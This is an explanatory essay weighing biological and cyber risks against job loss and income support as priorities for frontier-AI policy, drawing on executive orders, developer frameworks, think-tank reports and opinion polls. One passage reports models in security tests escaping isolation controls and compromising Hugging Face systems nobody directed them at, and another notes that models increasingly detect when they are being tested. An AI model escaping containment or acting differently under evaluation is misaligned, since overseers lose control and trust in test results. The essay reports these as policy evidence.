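# Biosecurity, cyber-defence, jobs and welfare as priorities for advanced-AI policy

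## What is being ranked and how it came onto one agenda

Advanced-AI policy consists of the laws, government programmes and company commitments that deal with the effects of the most capable AI systems. Officials, testers and legislators can't address all of these effects at once, so they take up some before others. Since 2023, much of the argument over which should come first has concerned biosecurity, cyber-defence, jobs and welfare. The first two concern attacks that AI could make easier, while jobs and welfare concern people's work and income once AI can do more of what employers now pay people to do.

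A policy domain can be ranked first for binding rules or for funding. A government could strictly regulate the biological dangers of AI models at little public cost, while spending far more on unemployment insurance. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore rank the domains differently if one is ranking them for rules and the other for funding.

### The four domains and their vocabulary

A *frontier AI model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing code and operating a computer. GPT-4 was the leading language model of 2023 but would not qualify as a frontier model today.

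*Biosecurity* means measures that keep people from causing disease outbreaks on purpose, and that detect and contain outbreaks that occur. Examples include locking up a laboratory's virus samples and watching for unusual clusters of illness. The worry about AI is *uplift*, or how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they had before, such as a search engine. If 10 of 100 novices can complete a laboratory procedure with internet access alone, and 25 of another 100 can do it with internet access and a model, the model's uplift is 15 percentage points. Researchers often measure uplift on harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. A study of real weapons work could itself violate national security laws or weapons treaties, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment whose advisory panel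 has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

One biological safeguard outside the AI model is *gene synthesis screening*, in which suppliers of made-to-order DNA check orders for dangerous sequences and check who is ordering. If an unknown customer ordered part of a dangerous virus, the supplier would hold the order and ask questions.

*Cyber-defence* means protecting computer systems from attack, including finding and fixing their flaws before attackers use them. Google, for example, used an AI agent called Big Sleep to find a memory flaw in a widely used database engine. A software flaw like this is a *vulnerability*, a working method of attacking through it is an *exploit*, and the change that removes it is a *patch*.

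Developers tie some of their safeguards to *capability thresholds*, which are levels of tested ability at which a model must have stronger safeguards. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a threshold that a model reaches when it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Staged access* means giving a powerful model to vetted users or defenders before, or instead of, the general public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, to roughly 50 partners so that they could search their own software for flaws. In June it extended the offer to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

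*Job displacement* is the loss of a job, or of the chance to get one, because AI does the work. A publisher displaces workers when it replaces a copywriter with an AI subscription or stops hiring junior copywriters because AI does their work. Hiring freezes are harder to count than dismissals because nobody files an unemployment claim.

*Welfare* here means social insurance and, above all, *income support*, such as unemployment insurance, wage insurance and cash transfers. Wage insurance temporarily pays a displaced worker who takes a lower-paid job part of the difference in wages. Jobs and welfare are separate domains because a government could protect household incomes while employment falls, or protect employment without changing benefits.

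*Societal resilience* covers defences outside the AI model that make an attack or shock harder to cause and easier to recover from. For example, a hospital with tested offline backups can keep treating patients after criminals lock its files and demand a ransom.

### From an executive order to a restricted model, 2023 to 2026

All four domains appear in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and evading human control by deception. Companies developing such models had to report their safety tests to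 the government, including tests of whether the models could help with biological weapons or with finding software vulnerabilities. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

In his executive order on AI, Biden asked for studies and guidance on workers. The Council of Economic Advisers was to report on AI's labour-market effects. The Secretary of Labor was to report on how unemployment insurance and other existing programmes could respond to displacement, and to write best practices for employers. Companies that trained very large models had to tell the government what those models could do in biology and cyber operations, but the order's section on workers did not require them to report anything about jobs.

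The same week, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government. The signatories wrote that they were "especially concerned" about frontier risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they added disinformation as a risk that AI may amplify. They mentioned employment once, in a list of areas of daily life where AI was already in use. They acknowledged significant risks in those areas too, but did not discuss job loss separately.

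President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, lawyers at Linklaters interpreted this as a turn towards lighter regulation. Meanwhile, developers began to act on biological risk under their own policies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger biological safeguards, and OpenAI activated comparable ones for its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had established that its model had crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that its model needed the safeguards, and OpenAI described its decision as precautionary in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

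Cyber risk changed government policy in the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April without releasing it to the public, and White House officials met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that month. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), the model led the administration to speed up policy work already under way. On 2 June Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. A legal commentary on Mondaq called this a notable departure for an administration that had consistently resisted measures it thought might impede AI. Both accounts attribute the change to what new models could do rather than to an attack.

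By July 2026 the two kinds of attack had separate entries in international research planning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists cyber misuse as one policy area and biological and chemical security as another. It also raises societal resilience to a main branch of safety research, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Its entry on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in the economy covers whether they are reliable and hard to hijack, but not the workers whose tasks they take over. Little can be concluded from that omission, because the document is an agenda for technical research and would not be expected to cover policies such as unemployment insurance reform.

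### Why biological and cyber capabilities count as cross-cutting

People who work on AI policy often call biological and cyber capabilities cross-cutting, partly because both come with a model's general ability rather than as separate products that a government could license or ban. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a new default model for everyday chat and paying users an updated one. In its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI treats both models as "High capability" in cybersecurity and also in biology and chemistry, a label that brings extra safeguards, even though people also use these models for tasks like planning a dinner.

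Claude Mythos Preview fits the pattern. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) described it as a general-purpose model similar to the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic restricted access to the whole model because of one capability.

General-purpose models also cross borders easily. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can then copy and run it. The developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than if the developer hosted it. A country that regulates its own companies well may still face attackers who use a foreign model. The Bletchley signatories had this in mind when they called many AI risks "inherently international".

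No single ministry is responsible for all of biosecurity or all of cyber-defence. For gene synthesis screening, Biden put the White House science office in charge and told it to consult eight other senior officials, including the Secretaries of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Health. He also divided cyber-defence among departments. The Treasury was to report on how banks should manage AI-related cyber risks, the Defense Department was to try out AI tools for repairing national security systems, and Homeland Security was to do the same for other government systems. Trump's order of June 2026 also divides the main cyber tasks among several bodies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency.

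The last reason is that the dangerous and useful skills are largely the same. A model that helps a scientist troubleshoot a vaccine experiment could help someone else troubleshoot an experiment meant to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues cite an early demonstration in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic. The overlap is even closer in software, because attackers and maintainers both begin by finding the flaw. Removing the skill from a model would therefore make it less useful for medicine and software repair. Anthropic tries to limit that loss by exempting some organisations from its biological filters after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules.

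Job displacement also meets most of these criteria. The same general-purpose models cause it across industries and countries, and the same ability both replaces workers and makes the work cheaper. The clearest difference is that labour ministries and benefit agencies already exist, and Biden could assign most of the work on displaced workers to one cabinet member. Being cross-cutting explains why biological and cyber risks take so much coordination, but it does not make them more important than job loss.

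### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

The most widely used classification of AI risks, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts them into three groups according to how the harm comes about. It places biological and cyber risks in one group and labour-market effects in another.

| Group | How the harm arises | Topics in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm | Criminal use of AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
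| Malfunctions | An AI system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Capable AI spreads widely through society and the economy | Labour-market impacts; human autonomy |

The scheme does not rank the risks. The writers make no policy recommendations, and they state that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe. They did narrow the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects but keeping labour markets. The word "systemic" can mislead readers who know European law, because the EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. An AI-assisted biological attack could therefore be a systemic risk under the Act and misuse in this scheme.

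The grouping has practical consequences because misuse involves an attacker who must complete several steps, and different people can interrupt each one. A developer can block a request or close an account, a DNA supplier can hold an order, and a software company can patch a flaw before anyone exploits it. If the safeguards are accurate, most other users barely notice them.

Job displacement has no such sequence. An employer buys a legal product, uses it as the developer intended and then needs fewer people. A lawyer's request to summarise a contract is the same whether she is saving her own time or replacing a paralegal. A filter therefore has no misuse to detect, and identity checks do not help because the customer is who she claims to be. A government can slow lawful adoption, which gives up some of the benefit, or it can deal with the results through income support, retraining and taxes.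 Developers pay for much of the work of making models safer, while income support is usually funded by public budgets or by contributions from employers and workers.

Evidence also arrives at different times. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. For biological and cyber misuse, a developer can at least test a model before release and add safeguards based on the results, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Testing whether a model can do a bookkeeper's tasks reveals much less about bookkeepers' jobs. Those depend on what thousands of employers decide afterwards and on whether cheaper bookkeeping brings in more customers, and the effect shows up in employment figures only after it has happened.

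The writers themselves warn that the boundary between the groups is blurry. The idea of an attacker to stop works least well in cyber-defence, where a request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner or from a thief, and the wording may not reveal which. That is one argument for staged access, in which access depends on who the user is instead of what they request. Some defences also work without anyone identifying an attacker. Cleaner indoor air slows a natural outbreak as well as a deliberate one, and ordinary unemployment insurance does not depend on whether a worker lost a job to AI or to a recession.

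## The case for putting biological and cyber risks first

People who would deal with biological and cyber risks first do not usually think that job loss is unimportant. Anthropic released a policy framework for job displacement together with Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), an essay in which the company's chief executive calls for binding safety rules. The claim is that attacks combine several features that make delay unusually costly. Put together from its main holders, the argument runs as follows:

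1. An attack could cause severe harm that is hard to reverse.
2. Frontier models may soon make such an attack possible or much easier.
3. Only a few developers build these models, and governments can have the models tested and hold the developers responsible.
4. Markets pay for less defence than society needs.
5. Stockpiles, disease surveillance and hardened computer systems take years to build.

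If all five hold, governments should act on these risks before others, with binding rules for developers and with money for defence.

### Which risks qualify, and how soon

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals written mainly for the US federal government, selects risks that could cause severe harm, would be hard to undo, and could "plausibly" be made possible by frontier models before long. In its view, four risks qualify: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It proposes detailed spending on societal resilience only for biological and cyber threats, because the useful measures there are the "clearest and most tractable".

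The criteria are looser than they look, because the word "plausibly" lets a risk qualify before anyone has estimated its probability. They also determine only whether each risk qualifies, without comparing expected losses. A wave of layoffs could meet the criteria for severity and timing, and whether it met the one for reversibility would depend on how many workers returned to their previous earnings.

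Amodei writes that he did not ask for binding rules earlier because the risks were still poorly understood. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help produce biological weapons that could threaten millions, but nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Lawmakers could later use that evidence to write narrower rules.

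He now thinks transparency is not enough. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model with strong cyber abilities, which he says created the potential to disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. He says biological risks "may soon follow". He wants the government to treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, with technical tests, audits and the power to block or reverse a release.

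Amodei's company built the model he cites, but other evidence supports him on cyber risk. Rosen and Covino write in *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly has cyber abilities similar to that model's. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during the company's own security tests. Its models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. This was a malfunction, not a criminal attack, but it shows that the ability exists. On biology, Rosen and Covino make a forecast much like Amodei's, that threats are likely to emerge without more safeguards.

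### Why the argument turns to developers and to public money

Egan, Michaels and Withers wrote in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI. They estimated that the US has about 74 percent of the world's AI computing power, almost all of it in private hands. A regulator would therefore have few companies to watch. Anthropic proposes covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order, but the financial tests exempt small companies and most universities.

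Testing those few companies is harder than finding them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, objected that the most important requirements depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Rosen and Covino list technical problems, including that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and that existing methods can't adequately measure how well safeguards work. Anthropic concedes that no mature system of independent evaluation exists and would start with developers' own tests plus at least one outside evaluator. The premise about testing does not seem to hold yet, but governments could make it true with a few years' work.

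The protection from rules that cover only a few American companies may also be temporary. Anthropic itself expects AI-assisted discovery of software flaws to spread well beyond the developers its rules would cover, and Rosen and Covino estimate that China's AI companies are seven to eight months behind the US frontier. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, raises a related problem and calls for stronger safeguards before releases that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. The rest of the argument is about how to use the time that such rules can provide.

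Companies would not spend that time building enough defences by themselves. Egan and colleagues write that the private sector lacks the commercial incentives to manage risks to the nation. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, its developer would lose customers and reputation, but most of the loss would fall on people who were never its customers. In software, banks and hospitals depend on free code whose volunteer maintainers earn nothing for keeping it secure, and OpenAI lists underfunded maintenance among problems that have persisted for decades. This premise is well supported, but it gives little reason to put attacks ahead of jobs, because private insurers also sell hardly any unemployment insurance, which is one reason governments provide it.

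Work on defences is urgent because surveillance systems, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis", according to Anthropic. A hospital network might need two years to replace its outdated equipment, while a foreign developer might match a restricted American model in eight months. Even if the hospitals began on the day the American model appeared, they would be exposed for sixteen months. Egan and colleagues also argue for acting early because a disaster could turn the public against AI for a long time, just as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades.

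### A public scale of hazard

Developers such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI currently write their own capability thresholds, as in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy paper from November 2026, would replace these with a government scale. The Washington Sun hosts the paper and linked to it in its newsletter of 17 November. But the paper names no author, so readers can't check whose interests are behind it, and it is weaker independent support than the two think-tank reports.

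*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes grading AI models much as American agencies already grade nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for agents such as the Ebola virus, and each level requires its own precautions. The federal standards institute, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define similar levels for AI models, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

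Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners do in banks, with full access to facilities and models. They would check whether a model's safeguards match its level while the company is still building it. They would deal only with national security, so they would have no say over business decisions. For military and intelligence uses, companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

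A government scale would stop each developer from deciding for itself what counts as dangerous. The comparison with pathogens is imperfect because a virus in a freezer keeps its properties, while a model becomes more capable when users connect it to tools and less dangerous when its developer adds a working filter. Agencies would have to grade the model together with its tools and safeguards, and grade it again after changes. Six months also looks optimistic, since the Institute for Security and Technology expects the necessary evaluation system to take several years. Data may be easier to grade. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a proposal for tiered controls on biological datasets, based on how much they could help someone misuse AI.

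Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a draft congressional bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Where biology and cyber-defence part ways

The two domains satisfy the premises for different reasons. A released pathogen replicates, spreads between people and evolves, so, as Anthropic puts it, a small breach can become a large one "without further action by the attacker". Biological attacks are rare, so defenders have few chances to learn from experience. Criminals attack computer systems every day, and most victims recover by restoring backups and installing patches. Some malicious programs also spread by themselves, but a software company can send a patch to millions of machines within days, faster than any health service can vaccinate a country.

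Some cyberattacks cause lasting damage. If an attacker destroys a power grid's control equipment, the operator may wait a long time for replacements, which is why Anthropic wants a reserve of this hardware. Such attacks fit the criterion of irreversibility much better than the theft of a customer database does.

AI also helps defenders more in software than in biology. OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage if they find and fix flaws before strong offensive tools become common. AI can speed up vaccine design too, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine. Some of the cyber problem is also not specific to AI. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, McKinney and Python (2026) argue that recent breaches may feel new because AI was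 involved, although long-standing security practices already exist. To the extent that they are right, enforcing ordinary security practices would achieve part of what others expect from rules for models.

The same argument therefore fits both domains only loosely. The case for biosecurity depends on how severe and lasting the worst outcome would be, though its timing is uncertain. The case for cyber-defence has strong evidence on timing and neglected maintenance, but weaker evidence that the harm would be irreversible. Someone could accept the case for biosecurity and still rank everyday cybercrime no higher than job loss. If frequent, mostly recoverable harm is enough to put cyber-defence near the top, advocates can't rank job loss lower on the grounds that it is gradual and workers recover.

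### Whether developers gain from the ranking

Critics can point out that the companies asking for these rules might profit from them. Anthropic already publishes most of the kinds of document that its framework would require. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and the top place in five of six areas, while its competitors xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fail. Rules modelled on Anthropic's practice would probably cost those rivals more. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft, another large company, asks for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. A focus on attackers could also suit developers in general, because it draws attention to misuse of their products and away from the jobs that ordinary use may replace.

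Defenders of the ranking can reply that the financial thresholds exempt small competitors. This fairly answers the charge of shutting out start-ups, but an exempt company could still train a dangerous model. Anthropic also argues against some policies that a self-interested company would be expected to want. It opposes replacing state laws with a weaker federal one, and says that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law.

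Many people with no AI models to sell want binding rules too. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders, asking that the government, "not AI companies", set the standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Concern about cyber threats also crosses party lines. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, jointly pressed the White House on AI safety and cyber-defence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. However, neither group was ranking these risks against jobs, and the coalition's letter is mostly about AI systems escaping control. Their support is therefore better evidence that binding safety rules have backing outside the industry than that those rules should come first.

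Share prices are weaker evidence. AI-related shares fell worldwide in September after leaders of several large companies called for slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Investors evidently did not expect a slowdown to enrich the industry as a whole, but a company already ahead could still benefit relative to its rivals.

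A company's interest in a conclusion is a good reason to look closely at who would write and apply the rules, though it doesn't make the company's premises false. One option in Anthropic's framework would bar the regulator from acting on its own assessment of risk. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding of significant danger by the developer or an outside evaluator. This protects companies from arbitrary treatment, but it makes enforcement depend heavily on evaluators whom the developers engage. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's own approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. The framework proposes remedies, including pooled funding and random assignment of evaluators, and the objection is much stronger against rules that omit them.

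### How little data there is on rare disasters

Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic from past cases. If such attacks caused a mass-casualty outbreak once every five years on average, at a constant rate, four years would still pass without one about 45 percent of the time (e^−0.8). If the average were once a century, the figure would be 96 percent. Four years without an outbreak would therefore be only about twice as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. Even that ratio overstates the strength of the evidence, because models change so quickly that the early years are a poor guide to the next one.

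Advocates accept part of this. Egan and colleagues warn against policies built "solely on speculative fears" and acknowledge that most early proposals will rely on projections. They reply that waiting is also risky, because effective protection takes time to develop. Having little data is also no reason to assume that the probability is low. Anthropic adds that many of its resilience measures would be worth the money however AI develops, since disease surveillance and respirators also help in natural outbreaks.

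That last reply is a good argument for public spending, but it does not justify blocking a model's release, which does some harm even if no attack was coming. To block a release, a government needs evidence about the model itself. Tests of uplift can supply some, although they measure what a person could do with the model, not how many people will try. Amodei himself opposed binding rules until the risks were clearly defined. Cyber risk now meets that standard. His essay gives much less evidence that biological risk does, even though the worst biological attack would do more damage than the worst cyberattack.

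## The case for putting jobs and income first

The case for biosecurity depends mostly on how bad an attack could be. Advocates of putting jobs first start with the far more likely prospect that employers will use AI to do work they now pay people to do. This doesn't require anyone to intend harm, so the argument doesn't depend on guessing how many people would attempt an attack. Advocates also argue that displacement would affect far more people than any single attack, that its effects would build up year by year, and that these effects would erode the tax revenue and political stability that every other policy needs.

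### How lost wages could affect everything else

The US labour force has about 170 million people. Suppose AI displaced 1 percent of them each year, and half of those never got back to their old earnings. After ten years, 8.5 million people would be permanently worse off, although no single year would have looked like an emergency. The 1 percent rate is hypothetical, and economists disagree about the real one. Job loss on this scale would seriously harm more people than most attacks, including all but a few cyberattacks, but the worst biological attacks could cause a pandemic that harms even more.

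The US government gets most of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, so it loses money when a wage disappears. If a company replaces an unmarried employee who earns $60,000 with software that costs $10,000, the government loses about $14,000 a year until that person finds other work. If the company keeps the whole saving as profit and pays the standard 21 percent corporate tax on it, the government gets back about $11,500. It gets back less if the company deducts new investments or records the profit abroad, and the government may also have to pay unemployment benefits. The net loss per job is fairly small if governments can tax the profits and large if they can't. This loss of revenue is a better argument for reforming taxes than for putting job loss ahead of attacks.

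The premise about political stability has some historical support. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), an economics paper, cites the Free Silver movement of the 1890s as a case where a major technological disruption led to calls for redistribution, with lasting effects on politics. The movement wanted the US to coin more silver so that debts would be easier to repay. One episode can't show how voters would react to AI, but mass layoffs could plausibly turn the public against it, just as Egan and colleagues fear a disaster could.

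### Unions and senators

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, launched a "workers first" initiative on AI in October 2025. It asked for stronger collective bargaining, limits on harmful uses of AI at work and a role for workers in developing the technology. In 2022, the European Trade Union Confederation had called for an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work, largely to control software that monitors and manages people. Many of these measures would help people who still have jobs, so they overlap only partly with the case about workers losing their jobs to AI.

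In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had no such requirement. A month before the bill, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, released a staff report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. His staff got the figure by having ChatGPT assess occupations, so it is weak evidence of how many jobs are at risk.

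None of this places jobs above preventing attacks. Hawley also introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have the government test advanced AI systems for catastrophic risks, so he evidently sees no need to choose between the two.

### Steering the technology itself

A government could guide innovation towards technologies that raise demand for workers, instead of letting AI develop freely and only sharing out the gains afterwards. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that such steering brings greater benefits when the social safety net is less efficient.

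Suppose, for example, that a government can encourage either an automated system or a tool that assists workers. With the automated system, owners would gain $160 million and workers would lose $60 million, so national income would rise by $100 million. With the tool, owners and workers would each gain $40 million, so national income would rise by only $80 million.

If moving money costs nothing, the automated system is better. The government can take $100 million from the owners and give it to the workers, who end up $40 million ahead, just as they would with the assistant. The owners end up $60 million ahead, compared with $40 million with the assistant. But if each dollar reaching a worker costs the owners two dollars, because of administration, tax avoidance and lost investment, the same transfer costs them $200 million and leaves them $40 million worse off than they started. With these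 numbers, the assistant is the better choice whenever delivering a dollar costs the owners more than $1.20, even though it creates less wealth.

Korinek and Stiglitz judge an innovation partly by whether it complements labour, that is, whether it makes workers more valuable instead of replacing them. An earlier draft (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) gives the example of intelligent assistants that make people more productive. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider how well paid the affected workers are and how much labour goes into producing the goods involved. Extra spending on home care, for instance, pays more in wages than the same spending on electricity. They analyse a tax on robots, which would make replacing people more expensive and so slow that kind of automation.

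*Steering Technological Progress* also concludes that steering at first becomes more useful as technology makes labour less valuable, but that past a critical threshold its benefits decline and governments should rely more on redistribution. For example, a tool that makes translators 20 percent faster does them little good once software can translate alone for almost nothing. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, which published another version of the paper, summarises the advice as steering technology in the short term while building new systems for the long term.

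If this is right, governments should address job loss through technology policy as well as benefits, and they should act while companies are still deciding what to build. General-purpose models make that difficult, because employers decide whether to use them to assist workers or replace them. Governments would probably find it easier to influence employers through taxes and subsidies than to regulate which models developers may train. The theory compares innovations with one another, so it can't show whether preventing job loss matters more than preventing epidemics.

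### What the public ranks highest

Most Americans consider it very important for AI policy to protect workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adents, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 points, that asked how important several aims should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that about 8 in 10 respondents called protecting workers "extremely" or "very" important. About as many said the same of keeping AI under human control, but only about half said so of promoting innovation. The aims reported in the article don't include preventing cyberattacks or biological weapons, and respondents could rate every aim as very important.

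Other surveys ask about AI in general. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five for the research website Our World in Data and found more negative than positive views in all of them. When the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent more excited than concerned. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about AI's effect on society, and 17 percent called it "extremely bad" while 2 percent called it "extremely good". These results show widespread unease, but not which danger people want governments to deal with first.

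*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, published by the AI developer Anthropic (2026), offers the closest thing to a direct comparison. It describes an online survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which the polling company YouGov conducted in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first, at 64 percent, and led among both Democrats and Republicans. Only two other harms, mental dependence on AI and misinformation, worried a majority, so terrorism must have worried fewer than half.

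The result runs against the company's own emphasis on attacks, so the question is less likely to have been biased. However, people could mark as many harms as they liked, so nobody had to choose between jobs and attacks. YouGov's respondents also sign up to take surveys, and Roser left out polls of this kind because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel.

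Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked respondents to choose which of two dangers concerned them more, but job loss was not an option. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Chapman University's spring 2026 survey of American fears does allow one comparison between the economy and attacks. AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, ahead of cyberterrorism, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). AI replacing people at work ranked lower, but still in the top 25.

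How people rank their concerns about AI depends on the options pollsters give them. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29 percent were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24 percent about blackouts and 21 percent about job loss. MacKenzie reports for Americans for Responsible Innovation that national security came first when Morning Consult asked more than 2,000 registered voters which AI issues they wanted the administration to address. That group commissioned the poll and campaigns for AI safety rules, so it had an interest in the result.

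People are also more likely to expect job losses across the country than to fear losing their own job. In a CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May, 65 percent expected AI to decrease the number of jobs available in the US. Semafor reports that nearly 8 in 10 people expected fewer jobs over the next decade in a survey by Bentley University and Gallup. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), published by Gallup, found that only 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

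People can also worry about something without wanting the government to put it first. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but just 6 percent listed AI among their two top issues. In Anthropic's survey, job loss was the most common fear, but people most wanted government action on privacy, child safety and companies' liability for harm.

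Polls can show that a government would have public support for protecting workers, but not how likely a biological attack is or whether a retraining programme would work. Most respondents know people who have lost jobs, but almost none have seen the results of a model's biological safety tests. The high ranking of jobs is therefore weak evidence about which danger is greater, though it is a good reason for elected governments to explain themselves if they put something else first.

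### Whether governments can compensate people later

Those who would put preventing attacks first have a strong reply: a government can compensate people who lose their jobs but not people who die. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* formalises the claim about jobs in a model where AI raises the wages of workers whose skills complement it, lowers the wages of those it can substitute for, and increases total output. Suppose one group's yearly pay rises from $60,000 to $100,000, while the pay of an equally large group falls from $60,000 to $40,000. Moving $30,000 from each winner to each loser leaves everyone with $70,000, more than they had before.

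The model assumes that people work the same amount whatever the tax rate, so redistribution does not reduce output. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument applies where that assumption fails. Compensating the losers also requires a government that can tax the winners. If an American AI system replaces call-centre workers in the Philippines, much of the gain may go to companies that the Philippine government cannot tax.

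Money may also fail to replace what a career provided. In their first draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) assumed that all able-bodied workers should be offered well-paid jobs, either because work gives people meaning or for political reasons. Job loss can also shorten lives. The economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied layoffs in Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s and found that death rates among long-serving men were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. Few men of working age die in any given year, so this means a few extra deaths per thousand displaced workers. If millions of workers lost their jobs, the same increase would mean thousands of deaths, which later payments could not reverse.

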